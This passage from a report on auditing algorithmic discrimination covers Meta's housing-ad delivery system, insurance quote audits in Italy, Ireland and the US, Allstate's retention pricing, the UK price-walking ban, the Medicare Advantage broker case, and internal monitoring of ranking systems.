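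Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to ads for jobs and credit, for which the settlement set no targets. In a smaller test, VRS seems to have corrected delivery much less for these categories than for housing. When the ad for the hair product was undeclared, its audience was 60 to 65 percent Black. That share was 43 to 44 percent when the ad was declared as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when it was declared as credit or employment. The test used only one ad and three repetitions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

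### Fewer viewers at a higher price

Meta presented VRS as a way to make the people who see a housing ad more closely reflect the people the advertiser wanted to reach. Imana and colleagues agree that it does, but they object that a balanced audience can be smaller and that the settlement allowed this.

In their tests, the copy that went through VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per thousand people reached. A landlord whose budget would have reached 50,000 people would reach about 45,100. Meta passes the cost on through the auction without telling the landlord that VRS has changed any bids. The results Meta's engineers published from their live test cover variance but not reach or cost.

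A system can look fairer even if nobody sees more ads, because the group that saw the most now sees fewer. This is called levelling down. In four of the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. But VRS can still increase the number of people in the underserved group who see an ad. If 30 percent of an ad's 1,000 viewers are Black, and VRS cuts the total to 900 but raises the share to 45 percent, the number of Black viewers rises from 300 to 405. If VRS cuts the total audience by 9.8 percent, a group gains viewers when its share rises by more than about a tenth, such as from 30 to just over 33 percent. VRS is therefore most likely to help people when the original skew was large. It is most likely to waste a landlord's money when the skew was small.

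Counting showings instead of people created another gap. If an ad is shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the showings and the variance is zero, even though 100 men have heard about the flat and only one woman has.

The targets also count every ad with more than 1,000 showings equally, whether it has 1,001 or a million. Meta could have met the 81 percent target for race without correcting the delivery of its largest campaigns. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The largest 19 percent of the ads accounted for 79 percent of the showings. They had no evidence that Meta had exempted its big advertisers, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the number of showings for ads that met the limit and ads that did not.

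In another experiment, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that went through VRS. The split campaigns reached more people in every group in the great majority of comparisons. Landlords cannot split their campaigns this way because Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender or using options related to race, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes for VRS. The experiment suggests that VRS reduced reach because of how Meta designed it, not because Meta aimed for a balanced audience.

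*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the American technology and civil rights non-profit Upturn, makes a similar case to lawyers and regulators. It draws on the evaluation by Imana and colleagues, and two members of that team gave Ebadolahi feedback, so it is not an independent test. It adds minimum standards that a regulator could write into the next settlement: count people reached, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, rule out levelling down, keep costs to advertisers low and visible, and give outside auditors the data they need.

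Ebadolahi also points out that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If 15 percent of showings go to Black women, 35 percent to Black men, 35 percent to white women and 15 percent to white men, then half go to women and half go to Black people. VRS would record a variance of zero for both sex and race, although Black women got less than half as many showings as Black men.

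### What changed when the settlement ended

Under the schedule that both sides gave the court, the settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026. The court's oversight, the targets and the outside review all depended on the settlement being in effect. The published terms did not require Meta to switch VRS off on that date or to keep it running.

The public record does not show which it did. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and updated that December, and the department last revised the page in January 2025. The mid-2024 results are therefore the latest an assessor can cite, and they do not show how Meta delivers housing ads now.

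An outsider can test whether VRS still works by repeating the experiment with declared and undeclared ads. Three pairs at $20 an ad would cost $120. If the hair-product ad's audience is again about 44 percent Black when the ad is declared as housing and over 60 percent Black when it is undeclared, VRS or something like it is still working. If the two copies have similar audiences, Meta has probably weakened the system or turned it off. The auditor should also record how many people each copy reached, since Meta may have made VRS cheaper for advertisers.

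### Redfin's minimum price

Ad delivery can exclude people through thousands of small auctions, and a single minimum-price rule can exclude them too. Redfin, an American online estate agency, used to set a minimum home price in each market and did not offer its own agents' services for homes below it. An agent's work costs about the same whatever the home's price, but the commission rises with the price. If a sale costs an agency $4,000 in staff time and its commission is 2.5 percent, it loses money on any home that sells for less than $160,000.

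The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, and several local groups sued Redfin in 2020. They alleged that its minimum home price policy denied service to buyers and sellers in communities of colour far more often than to those in white areas. Redfin said it did not know how to sell the cheapest homes while paying its agents a decent wage. In 2022 it settled for $4 million and agreed to change the policy.

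The minimum worked like the $2 floor on the imaginary loan site, except that the loan site's floor depended on a prediction about each borrower, while Redfin's depended only on the home's price and the market. Because house prices in many American cities already follow racial lines, the rule could produce racial disparities without using any information about the owner. An owner whose home fell below the minimum could still hire another agent, but she could not get Redfin's service, including its lower fees.

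Such a rule is also much easier to audit than an auction. An auditor can collect a few hundred addresses from across a city, record whether the site offers an agent for each, and compare the results with census data on the neighbourhoods. Because the rule is fixed, the results will not change from hour to hour.

### Whether seeing fewer ads means losing a home

Platforms can fairly object that a person who does not see an ad may still find the same flat on a listing site, through a friend or from a sign in the window. The effect of ad delivery on access to housing therefore depends on how many tenants find their homes through ads.

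Suppose a new building has 200 flats, and half of the people who want one are Black. Social media ads bring in 80 of the tenants, and the other 120 come from sources that reach everyone equally. If only 30 percent of the ad's viewers are Black, and all viewers are equally likely to rent, the ads bring in 24 Black tenants instead of 40. The building ends up with 84 Black tenants instead of 100. If the landlord relied only on the ads, the building would have 60. Some people who missed the ad will find the building anyway, so the true loss is probably smaller.

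No audit of Facebook has measured this loss directly. Ali and colleagues counted the people who saw their ads, as did Imana and colleagues, and Guidehouse counted how many times ads were shown. None of them followed viewers to see who signed a lease.

The nearest evidence comes from Creating Moves to Opportunity, a randomised trial in Seattle and the surrounding county that gave some families with housing vouchers help searching for a home. About 53 percent of them moved to neighbourhoods where children tend to do well, against 15 percent of the families without the help. The trial shows that obstacles in the search can determine where people live even when they have the means to pay. But the help included money for deposits and staff who dealt with landlords, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of seeing one more ad.

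A large landlord could measure how ad delivery affects who rents its flats. It could advertise a random half of its vacancies on Facebook, list all of them everywhere else, and compare the applicants and tenants for each half. If the flats advertised on Facebook had noticeably fewer Black tenants than the others, ad delivery would be the likely cause. The landlord would have to estimate race, which would introduce errors, or ask tenants to state it voluntarily.

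### What the Fair Housing Act covers

The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse a person a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. A separate clause bans housing ads that indicate a preference for or against any of these groups. Another covers access to estate agents' services and applies to cases like Redfin's.

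The advertising clause answers part of the objection because it does not require anyone to have lost a home, but it fits targeting better than delivery. An ad that Meta shows mainly to white users may contain nothing that indicates a preference, since its text is the same for everyone. A claim about delivery more naturally rests on the words "make unavailable", which makes the link between seeing an ad and getting a home much more important. The Justice Department's case against Meta ended in a settlement, which left this question open.

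When a claim under the Act rests on effects alone, the Supreme Court requires the plaintiff to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. Paired ads are well suited to showing this because both face the same competition, so the difference in their delivery isolates the platform's own choices.

Platforms can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence, since it protects websites from liability for what their users publish. Facebook argued that its advertisers alone decide where and when their ads appear. Ali and colleagues called this misleading, because Facebook's system decides who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser chose. Courts ask whether a platform contributed materially to the illegal conduct. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court revived a suit by a woman who said she saw fewer housing ads than a white friend who ran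 the same search. It held that Section 230 did not bar her claims at that stage, because they concerned Facebook's own tools for selecting audiences. That reasoning seems to apply at least as well to ad delivery, which advertisers do not control.

Federal guidance is less settled than the statute. In 2024 HUD warned in guidance on digital platforms that delivery systems for housing ads, as well as targeting tools, could break the law. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on effects alone, and HUD began to withdraw fair housing guidance later that year. An assessor should check whether the 2024 document is still in force before citing it. Such guidance never had the force of law, so withdrawing it would not change the Act. Private individuals and fair housing groups can still sue, as they did over Redfin and Facebook, and they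 can run paired ads without a regulator's help.

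## Auditing insurance quotes and broker referrals

Renters cannot see the housing ads they were not shown, but a driver who fills in a form on an insurance comparison site gets a list of prices, and an auditor can fill in the same form thousands of times. The results are harder to interpret than to collect. One driver's list can be worse than another's because insurers expect her to cost more to insure, because they expect her to pay more without switching, or because some of them did not quote her at all.

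The law treats these practices differently. Charging riskier people more is a normal part of insurance. Some regulators allow insurers to charge people more because they are unlikely to switch, and others ban it. An insurer can usually decline to quote, unless a rule requires it to accept everyone. An audit that records only the price cannot distinguish between these practices.

### Two drivers with the same risk

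Suppose drivers M and N each cost their insurer $600 a year on average in claims and expenses, and each pays $700. M compares prices every year, while N lets her policy renew. The insurer can renew each of them at $700 or $800, and its software predicts how many people like them would stay.

| Renewal price | People like M who stay | Expected profit on M | People like N who stay | Expected profit on N |
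|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 90% | 0.90 × $100 = $90 | 96% | 0.96 × $100 = $96 |
| $800 | 40% | 0.40 × $200 = $80 | 90% | 0.90 × $200 = $180 |

The insurer earns most by charging M $700 and N $800. N pays $100 a year more for the same risk, even if nobody at the company thinks she drives worse than M. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, calls this pricing by "elasticity of demand", meaning how strongly a customer reacts to a higher price.

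The insurer expects to spend 86 cents of every dollar M pays and 75 cents of every dollar N pays. If premiums followed risk alone, the two figures would be about equal. An auditor who has the company's expected costs can therefore compare this ratio between groups of customers. N can run a test without those costs by asking for a quote as a new customer on the day her renewal notice arrives. If the insurer quotes her $700 instead of the $800 on the notice, the extra $100 is a charge for staying.

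Now add driver P, who would cost $1,400 a year to insure. The insurer would cover her for $1,600, but its settings on the comparison site exclude people like her, so the cheapest quote she sees is $1,900 from another company. An auditor who looked only at the cheapest price would attribute the whole gap between P and the others to risk, although $300 of it comes from the missing quote.

### Running a quote audit

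The auditor submits pairs of profiles that differ in one respect and records the premium and the number of quotes for each. Made-up drivers work where the site sets prices from the form alone. Where insurers check credit files or driving records, the auditor needs matched volunteers, as with loans.

Drivers can rarely run this test on themselves. A man quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* said Italian insurers already have his details, linked to his tax code, so he cannot see what they would charge someone else.

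Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, ran a test of this kind on a popular Italian comparison site in July 2020. They varied gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, yearly mileage and claims class, a score from 1 for the best record to 18 for the worst. They tested all 2,160 permitted combinations and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

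Prices can drift during a test, so the order of the queries matters. Fabris and colleagues sent the 12 profiles that differed only in gender and birthplace one after another, in random order. They then repeated the first profile as a control to measure noise, as loan audits do with identical borrowers. The average of the five cheapest quotes differed by €5 or less in 89 percent of these control pairs, but in fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that differed only in birthplace.

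The number of quotes needs its own control. Identical profiles got a different number 17 percent of the time, always by a single quote.

### Birthplace and missing quotes in Italy

EU law forbids insurers to use gender in setting premiums. In 2014 the Italian insurance regulator, IVASS, asked companies to stop letting country of birth affect car insurance prices, but the online forms still ask for both. Fabris and colleagues compared the five cheapest quotes and found that drivers born in Ghana were typically quoted €84 more than otherwise identical drivers born in Milan. The gap was €78 for drivers born in Laos and €53 for those born in Naples. Gender could raise or lower the price, with a median difference of zero.

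The surcharge for people born in Laos is hard to explain by risk, because only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, too few for any insurer to have learned much from their claims. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or gender at all, so the business does not depend on either.

To check whether the comparison site was responsible, Fabris and colleagues collected quotes from one insurer's own website six months later. The insurer typically quoted drivers born in Ghana €213 more than drivers born in Milan, compared with €243 more for the same product on the comparison site. The surcharge therefore came mainly from the insurer.

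The site listed quotes from cheapest to most expensive, so their order could not steer customers towards companies that paid it a higher commission. But drivers had unequal access to companies. One insurer never appeared for 18-year-olds, and another never appeared for drivers in the worst claims class. A third quoted every profile in Rome or Milan but only 26 percent of those in Naples. On average, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds saw 9.8.

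These missing quotes cost people money. In 26 percent of the pairs that differed only in age, the company with the cheapest quote for the 32-year-old was missing from the 18-year-old's page. Fabris and colleagues also looked at the 5 percent of gender pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84 percent of them, the company that was cheapest for the man was missing from the woman's page. Someone recording only prices would have concluded that insurers charged women more, when in most of these cases the man's cheapest insurer had not quoted the woman.

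In an earlier test of seven profiles on six sites, IVASS had noticed shorter lists for riskier drivers, which some sites blamed on timeouts. Timeouts would not explain why every 18-year-old was skipped, and Fabris and colleagues concluded that the gaps looked deliberate. They could not tell from their data whether the insurer or the site made the choice. An auditor could find out by requesting the missing quote on the insurer's own website. Who made the choice would matter legally in Italy, where insurers must offer compulsory liability cover to every driver.

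Every profile in the 2020 audit got at least five quotes, but some drivers faced higher costs because companies were missing from their results. By the three-question test, leaving out those companies was not an eligibility decision.

### Repeating the audit

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) repeated the Italian audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, reported in *Testing software for non-discrimination*. Of the people who took out car or motorbike cover in 2022, 54 percent had consulted a comparison site, including some who bought elsewhere. Birthplace still affected prices. The five cheapest quotes were typically €252 higher for drivers born in Morocco than for those born in Milan, and €128 higher for drivers born in China.

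Rondina and colleagues found a surcharge of €113 for drivers born in Naples, about double the 2020 figure, but this is weak evidence that discrimination grew. They added education, marital status and employment to the profiles and dropped 18-year-olds, so the two audits averaged over different drivers. Repeated audits would be easier to compare if they kept a fixed set of profiles and added new ones separately.

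The pattern of missing quotes was more complex this time. One company quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco. Another quoted almost every driver in the worst claims class and none in the other classes. Rondina and colleagues suggest this may be because such drivers bring in more revenue. Age made no clear difference to the number of quotes, but this audit left out 18-year-olds, so the first audit's largest age effect may have persisted undetected.

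### When the neighbourhood stands in for the person

Changing one attribute at a time shows whether an insurer uses that attribute directly, but not whether something else on the form acts as a proxy for it. *Pricing risk*, Byrne's 2024 audit of ten Irish insurers, gathered nearly 40,000 quotes using names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. Changing the name made no significant difference within the same location. But quotes were higher in places with more crime, more deprivation and more ethnic diversity, and drivers from expensive areas also paid a larger penalty for a claim.

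*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) simulates insurance pricing with gender removed from the model. The premiums still discriminated by gender because smoking was correlated with gender.

When premiums differ between postcodes, an auditor needs to know how much of the difference reflects claims costs. ProPublica, an American news organisation, collected the premiums that 34 insurers quoted in 923 Illinois ZIP codes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) compares these premiums with the state's average claims cost in each area.

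The usual statistical formula can mislead here because quotes are not random draws. At a given moment, an insurer gives the same profile the same premium every time. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that the usual formula showed evidence of discrimination by proxy at none of the 34 insurers, while a corrected formula showed it at all 34.

That reversal is more a reason for caution about the method than a conclusion about Illinois. The industry objected that the state's average is a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. The demographic data also described neighbourhoods, not individual customers. And because the data include a price for every insurer in every ZIP code, they cannot show whether any insurer failed to quote.

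### Allstate's plan for Maryland

An outside audit can miss pricing based on willingness to pay, because such pricing depends on a prediction about the customer that isn't on the quote form. One of the clearest public examples comes from a regulator's files in Maryland, where Allstate, a large American insurer, proposed a "retention model" for car insurance, which it said would limit cancellations caused by sudden price rises. After the regulator asked questions, the company submitted thousands of pages, including data on how the plan would affect each customer.

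The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed the documents with Consumer Reports (2020), an American consumer group. They found that a supposedly complex algorithm amounted to a "suckers list" of customers who already spent a lot, from whom Allstate would extract more money than from others. That result is compatible with Allstate's stated aim of preventing cancellations, which requires holding prices down for customers who would otherwise leave, like M, but not for those who would stay, like N.

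Maryland rejected Allstate's plan, according to Honaker (2020). The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret "Suckers List"* (2020) reports that in April 2020, Texas policyholders sued Allstate over its pricing, citing the investigation. Because the Maryland evidence describes a proposal, it shows how the model would have affected those customers, but not what Allstate charged customers elsewhere.

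The Markup's method is easy to reuse because The Markup took the tables from Maryland's public database of insurance filings and published its code. An auditor can search another state's filings for a retention or price-sensitivity model, then check whether customers with the same expected claims would get different price increases.

### The UK ban on charging loyal customers more

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied the same practice in the UK's home and motor insurance markets, where it was called price walking. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices, then raised the premium at each renewal. In its interim findings, reported in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*, the regulator estimated that about six million customers were losing out. They could have saved around £1.2 billion a year, or about £200 each, by paying the average premium for their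 risk.

Since January 1, 2022, firms must not charge customers renewing home or motor insurance, including add-on products, more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA confirms proposals to prohibit price walking* (2021) describes other parts of the same package of rules, including a duty to consider whether products offer fair value and measures against practices that make switching harder.

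The FCA assessed the results in *An evaluation of our GIPP remedies* (2025). The accompanying FCA publication, *Premium hikes driven by claims costs*, reports that the reforms were having the intended effect on the price gap between new and existing customers in both markets. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* adds that the extra cost of staying with one insurer has fallen.

A smaller gap between new and renewal prices does not mean that customers pay less overall. Suppose an insurer charged 100 new customers £400 each and 100 renewing customers £520 each. It could comply by charging everyone £400 or by charging everyone £460. Both close the gap, but at £460 customers pay the same total as before, because new customers pay £60 more and renewing customers pay £60 less. You cannot tell from average premiums which happened, because claims costs have also raised them. In the FCA's sample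 of 12 insurers, these costs were the biggest cause of recent increases in motor premiums.

The ban ties the renewal price to the new-customer price, which stops insurers from pricing by how long someone has stayed. It does not by itself require insurers to give the same quote to two new customers with the same risk. A firm could still predict on someone's first visit that she will accept a high price and charge her that price from the start, so auditors can check for this.

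### The Medicare Advantage broker case

Quote audits do not cover telephone sales, where a broker can decide which plans a caller hears about. The US Justice Department has alleged that three large brokers based that choice on what insurers paid them.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover, and the government pays them a fixed monthly amount for each member. Roughly a third of members use a broker to help them choose a plan, according to Healthcare Dive.

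In May 2025, the Justice Department accused the insurers Aetna, Humana and Elevance Health, formerly Anthem, of paying illegal kickbacks to the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote from 2016 to at least 2021. In *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint*, the department put the total at hundreds of millions of dollars and alleged that the brokers directed people to the insurers that paid the most, whether or not the plans suited them.

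Federal rules cap what an insurer may pay a broker for enrolling someone. The government alleges that insurers used marketing payments to buy enrolments above the cap. At the time, insurers could also pay fair market value for services other than selling insurance. In one alleged deal, Humana agreed to pay SelectQuote $742,500 for 4,210 sales, about $176 each.

According to the complaint described in Chief Judge Denise Casper's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the brokers delivered those sales by changing their agents' bonuses, creating teams that sold only one insurer's plans and "shutting off" competing insurers in some states. The complaint also alleges that they put insurer-specific "overrides" into the software that scores incoming calls, to inflate a call's value. If that is right, the brokers were ranking callers by commission.

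Aetna and Humana allegedly made payments to brokers conditional on limiting how many disabled people under 65 they enrolled. In response, brokers allegedly avoided calls from disabled people, stopped telephone sales to them in certain states and switched off online enrolment buttons. The Justice Department says the insurers regarded these people as less profitable.

Insurers in the programme agree not to discriminate in enrolment, but someone whose call goes unanswered gets no refusal letter. They could still apply to the insurer directly or through Medicare, which would reduce the effect of the unanswered call on their access to coverage.

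An auditor could test for the alleged conduct with pairs of callers, one aged 67 and the other 55 and disabled, who need the same doctors and drugs. The auditor would record how long each caller waits, which insurers the agent mentions and whether the agent offers to enrol them. The auditor can also check online whether the enrolment button disappears when the date of birth changes. Callers should stop before enrolling, since a real enrolment could disrupt their cover.

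### The defendants' reply and the state of the case

KFF Health News' *Trump's DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying 'Kickbacks' to Brokers* reports that all the companies deny the allegations. In their motion to dismiss, they argued that Congress and the Medicare agency had authorised marketing payments, and that the government had not shown that the payments exceeded market value. They pointed to the agency's 2009 guidelines, which defined marketing to include steering a person towards a plan. Law360's *United States et al v. eHealth, Inc. et al* reports that the insurers also accused the government of using the lawsuit to impose limits on broker costs that it had failed to obtain by other means. Courts had by then delayed parts of a 2024 federal rule restricting such payments.

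On March 25, 2026, Casper dismissed the unjust enrichment claim and let the other seven counts go ahead. She reasoned that the guidelines described marketing activities and did not permit payments for enrolments under the label of marketing. She gave more weight to what the parties did than to what their contracts called it. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling means the alleged conduct would break the law if proved.

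*Federal Court Greenlights Novel FCA Theory Linking Disability Discrimination to False Claims*, by Silberberg, Ryzhova and Sheflin, stresses the part of the decision about disabled people. The court accepted that an insurer that discriminates against them in enrolment may be making a false claim when it bills the government. The insurer could then face triple damages for what looks like a choice of marketing audience.

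In *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026), filed on April 30, the companies asked the judge to reconsider one legal issue in the kickback counts. The United States (2026) opposed the motion in May, arguing that the judge had already understood and answered the companies' argument about what counts as an "item" or "service" under the kickback law. In June the whistleblower who started the case dropped the claims the government had not taken up, and the United States agreed.

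The surviving counts have moved to the evidence-gathering stage, and there has been no trial. Assessors who cite the case should describe the conduct as alleged and check the court docket for a ruling on reconsideration before relying on the kickback counts.

### MediaAlpha and the quotes that never came

Some insurance sites fail a quote audit because they show no quotes. In August 2025, the FTC sued MediaAlpha, an American company that sells leads to insurers, telemarketers and other lead sellers. Buyers paid roughly $1.5 billion for about 119 million leads on its platform in 2024, or about $12.60 each.

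According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), visitors to sites such as ObamacarePlans.com expected to compare health plans. The form asked for their income, household size and health conditions, including cancer and diabetes, and ended with a "See Plans and Prices" button. The FTC alleged that the next page typically showed advertisements, many leading to another form. It also alleged that MediaAlpha auctioned the visitors' details, often to several buyers, and could sell a live call for more than $100.

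Plans that comply with the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, must cover people with existing conditions without charging them more. A diabetic's answers to the health questions could still affect who bids for her lead. An auditor could check MediaAlpha's sales logs to see whether leads that disclosed a serious illness sold less often, or to different buyers.

The FTC's charges concerned deception, false claims of government affiliation and robocalls, so the settlement did not test that question. MediaAlpha agreed to pay $45 million. According to the FTC's summary, the order bars misleading claims and requires the company to get people's express informed consent before collecting or selling their data. It does not stop the company, once it has consent, from selling a lead to the highest bidder, much as a ping tree does.

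### Insurance rules that reach marketing

Rules about premiums miss much of this conduct, because they apply only once an insurer has quoted. Some insurance laws reach further back.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Private Insurance Code, Article 132 | Insurers | Offer compulsory car liability cover to every driver |
| Italian Private Insurance Code, Article 132-bis | Agents and brokers | Tell customers the premiums of every insurer they have an agreement with |
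| Medicare Advantage rules | Insurers | Do not discriminate in enrolment, and keep broker pay within the cap |
| Colorado Senate Bill 21-169 (2021) | Insurers | Do not let outside data or models discriminate unfairly in any insurance practice, including marketing |

Colorado's law is the broadest in the table. It covers outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and the algorithms and predictive models that use it. The statute defines insurance practices to include marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims management. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of such data correlates with race, sex, disability or another listed characteristic and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for a group with that characteristic. The outcome must also go beyond what the underlying practice, including its losses and costs, can reasonably justify.

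Colorado's definition is based on outcomes, so an auditor's measurements matter more under it than under the federal lending rules as rewritten in 2026. Suppose an insurer uses purchased data to choose which shoppers' referrals to buy on a marketplace like EverQuote, and it buys far fewer referrals for Black shoppers. That is marketing, and the result under the Colorado test would depend on whether expected claims and costs justify the difference.

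The state's insurance regulator implements the law one type of insurance at a time, starting with life insurers in 2023 and extending its governance rules to private car and health insurers in 2025. The law places the duty on insurers, so it reaches a lead seller's own ranking mainly through the insurers that use it. Coverage elsewhere is less complete. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, for example, leaves out motor and home insurance.

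### Whether insurers may choose their customers

Insurers can reasonably argue that they must be free to choose which business to seek. A company with no claims history for 18-year-olds would have to guess their premiums. Specialising can also help people whom other insurers avoid, as with the Italian insurer that quoted only for the worst claims class. A reluctant insurer could easily meet a duty to quote everyone without helping anyone, for example by quoting an 18-year-old €9,000. An auditor checking compliance with such a duty should therefore count only realistic quotes, such as those no more than twice the cheapest.

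As with loan sites, having several competitors helps a driver only if they decide differently. If ten insurers decide independently and each has a 50 percent chance of declining a certain kind of driver, all ten will decline about one such driver in a thousand. If all ten rely on the same purchased score, the chance of getting no quote may be 50 percent. An assessor should therefore ask whether the insurers that declined share a data supplier.

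The defence is weaker where the insurer cannot set its own price. A car insurer that expects a driver to cost $1,400 can charge her $1,600 and profit. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives an amount set by the government, so it gains by not enrolling someone whose care it expects to cost more than that. Rules against turning people away matter most in such a market, and Congress and the regulators already prohibit Medicare Advantage insurers from doing so.

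The defence that an insurer is free to choose its risks also does not cover everyone in the chain. The insurer has a reason to choose because it pays the claims, which a broker or comparison site does not. If a comparison site leaves out a quote because of its commission, and the insurer would have quoted the driver directly, the site cannot rely on that defence.

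## Watching a system from inside for a change of function

A company that runs a ranking has the formula, contracts and logs, whose contents outside auditors have to infer. It can still fail to notice that its comparison tool now determines who gets a loan. Often nobody wrote down what the tool was for, and the weekly reports cover only clicks and income.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found no trusted guidelines that a company could follow to monitor an AI system after release. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on 87 papers and three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. It mainly concerns generative AI, but they consider it relevant to other machine learning too.

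### A dated record of purpose

The company can start with one page that fixes what the ranking is for on a given day. For the imaginary loan site, it might look like this:

| Question | Entry for January 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is the output for? | Helping a visitor compare loans by total cost |
| Who receives it? | The visitor. Lenders receive her form, but no score or position |
| What may they do with it? | The visitor may choose an offer. Staff may use totals for planning, but not to decide whom to phone |
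| Whom must it never exclude? | Anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of approval from a lender that has given the site its criteria |

An entry such as "improve the customer's experience" would be useless, because no later change could contradict it. The last entry matters most, and an engineer should be able to test it against the logs. The page should also include a few figures from the same day, such as the minimum payment for display, the number of lenders and the share of visitors who see no loan.

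Those figures give the company a baseline, and it should always compare new results with that baseline. Suppose 4 percent of visitors see no loan in January 2026, and the company reviews the system only if that share rises by more than 1 point in a quarter. If the share rises by 0.8 points every quarter, the company never reviews the system, and two years later more than 10 percent of visitors see no loan.

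The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to replace a 2011 text. It recommends that banks begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose and consider fresh analysis when they extend the model beyond its original application. A bank may treat a model as unimportant, but it should then watch for conditions that would make the model important. A comparison tool that is turning into a gatekeeper fits that description well. The guidance is not binding, and the regulators wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a comparison site would have to adopt it voluntarily.

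The record should include the system's settings and the reasons for them. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers who build recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. Half had trouble reusing their companies' earlier fairness measures. One could find the old code and comments but, without the context, could not tell whether the code still applied.

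An expiry date helps too. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes permits for high-risk AI systems that cover a stated use and lapse after a set time. Even without a regulator, a company could let its record expire after a year and return to the last approved version of the ranking unless someone renews the record. A permit tied to a stated use works only if somebody notices that the use has changed, but an expiry date makes the company check even when nobody has.

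Companies also need to update the record. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, uses monitoring results to revise the statement of the system's context. But staff may rewrite the purpose each time the system goes beyond it, until the record describes whatever the system does. The company can guard against this by keeping every old version and having someone outside the sales team sign each new one.

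### Events that should force a review

A comparison tool can become a gatekeeper through a change in its objective, its buyers, people's alternatives or people's reliance on it. Each of these leaves a trace somewhere in the company:

| Event | Where it shows | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| A new training label | Training settings and release notes | How many people would lose every loan on their page |
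| A new buyer | Billing records and access logs | Whether the buyer lends money, and what else it sells |
| A new minimum payment | Dated history of the ranking settings | The lowest chance of approval at which each lender still appears |
| A new use in a contract | The contract, its data schedule and sales presentations | Whether the buyer may refuse people because of a score |
| Staff follow the output more closely | Call records and logs of staff overrides | How many low-ranked people staff still contact |
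| Fewer alternatives | Lender list, public register of lenders and exclusivity clauses | How many people shown nothing find a loan elsewhere |

A reviewer can check a new label or minimum before release by replaying old searches. For example, the site can run last month's 10,000 searches through the old and new settings and count the visitors who would have seen a loan under the old settings but none under the new ones. The reviewer should watch the minimum's effect as well as its value, because a lender that cuts its payment can disappear from some pages even though the minimum is still $2.

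A company that borrows the banks' definition of a model will miss some of these events. The Federal Reserve excludes from that definition simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Under it, a new training label would lead to a review, but a new $2 minimum might not, even though the minimum can remove more people's loans.

The last two events in the table happen gradually, so the company needs a threshold for each. Suppose call-centre staff depart from the ranked order for 20 percent of leads in January and 4 percent in June. They may have learned that the ranking is good, or they may have too little time to question it. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, so the reviewer has to ask the staff and check how long they spend on each lead.

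The review also has to happen before the change goes live. At the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, the fairness team typically got involved only after engineers had shipped a model for testing on real users. Most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on its feedback. They usually agreed to remove a single input, but one said that anything that took a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". Reviewers who cannot stop a release will probably lose that discussion when the change makes money.

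### Measuring the access effect with a holdout

Replaying old searches shows which offers disappear from a page, but not whether people then find a loan elsewhere. The company can find out with a randomised holdout, in which a small, randomly chosen share of visitors see a reference ranking while everyone else sees the live one. Because the groups are chosen at random, they differ only by chance in credit history, income and persistence. The difference in the share who obtain a loan is therefore an estimate of the access effect.

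Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 10 percent of people obtaining a loan under the reference ranking to 8 percent under the live one. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the ranking has no effect (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The standard values for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people needed in each group is:

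n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

With 3,200 people in each group and results of 10 and 8 percent, the access effect is −2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Detecting a fall half as large, from 10 to 9 percent, would take about 13,500 people per group.

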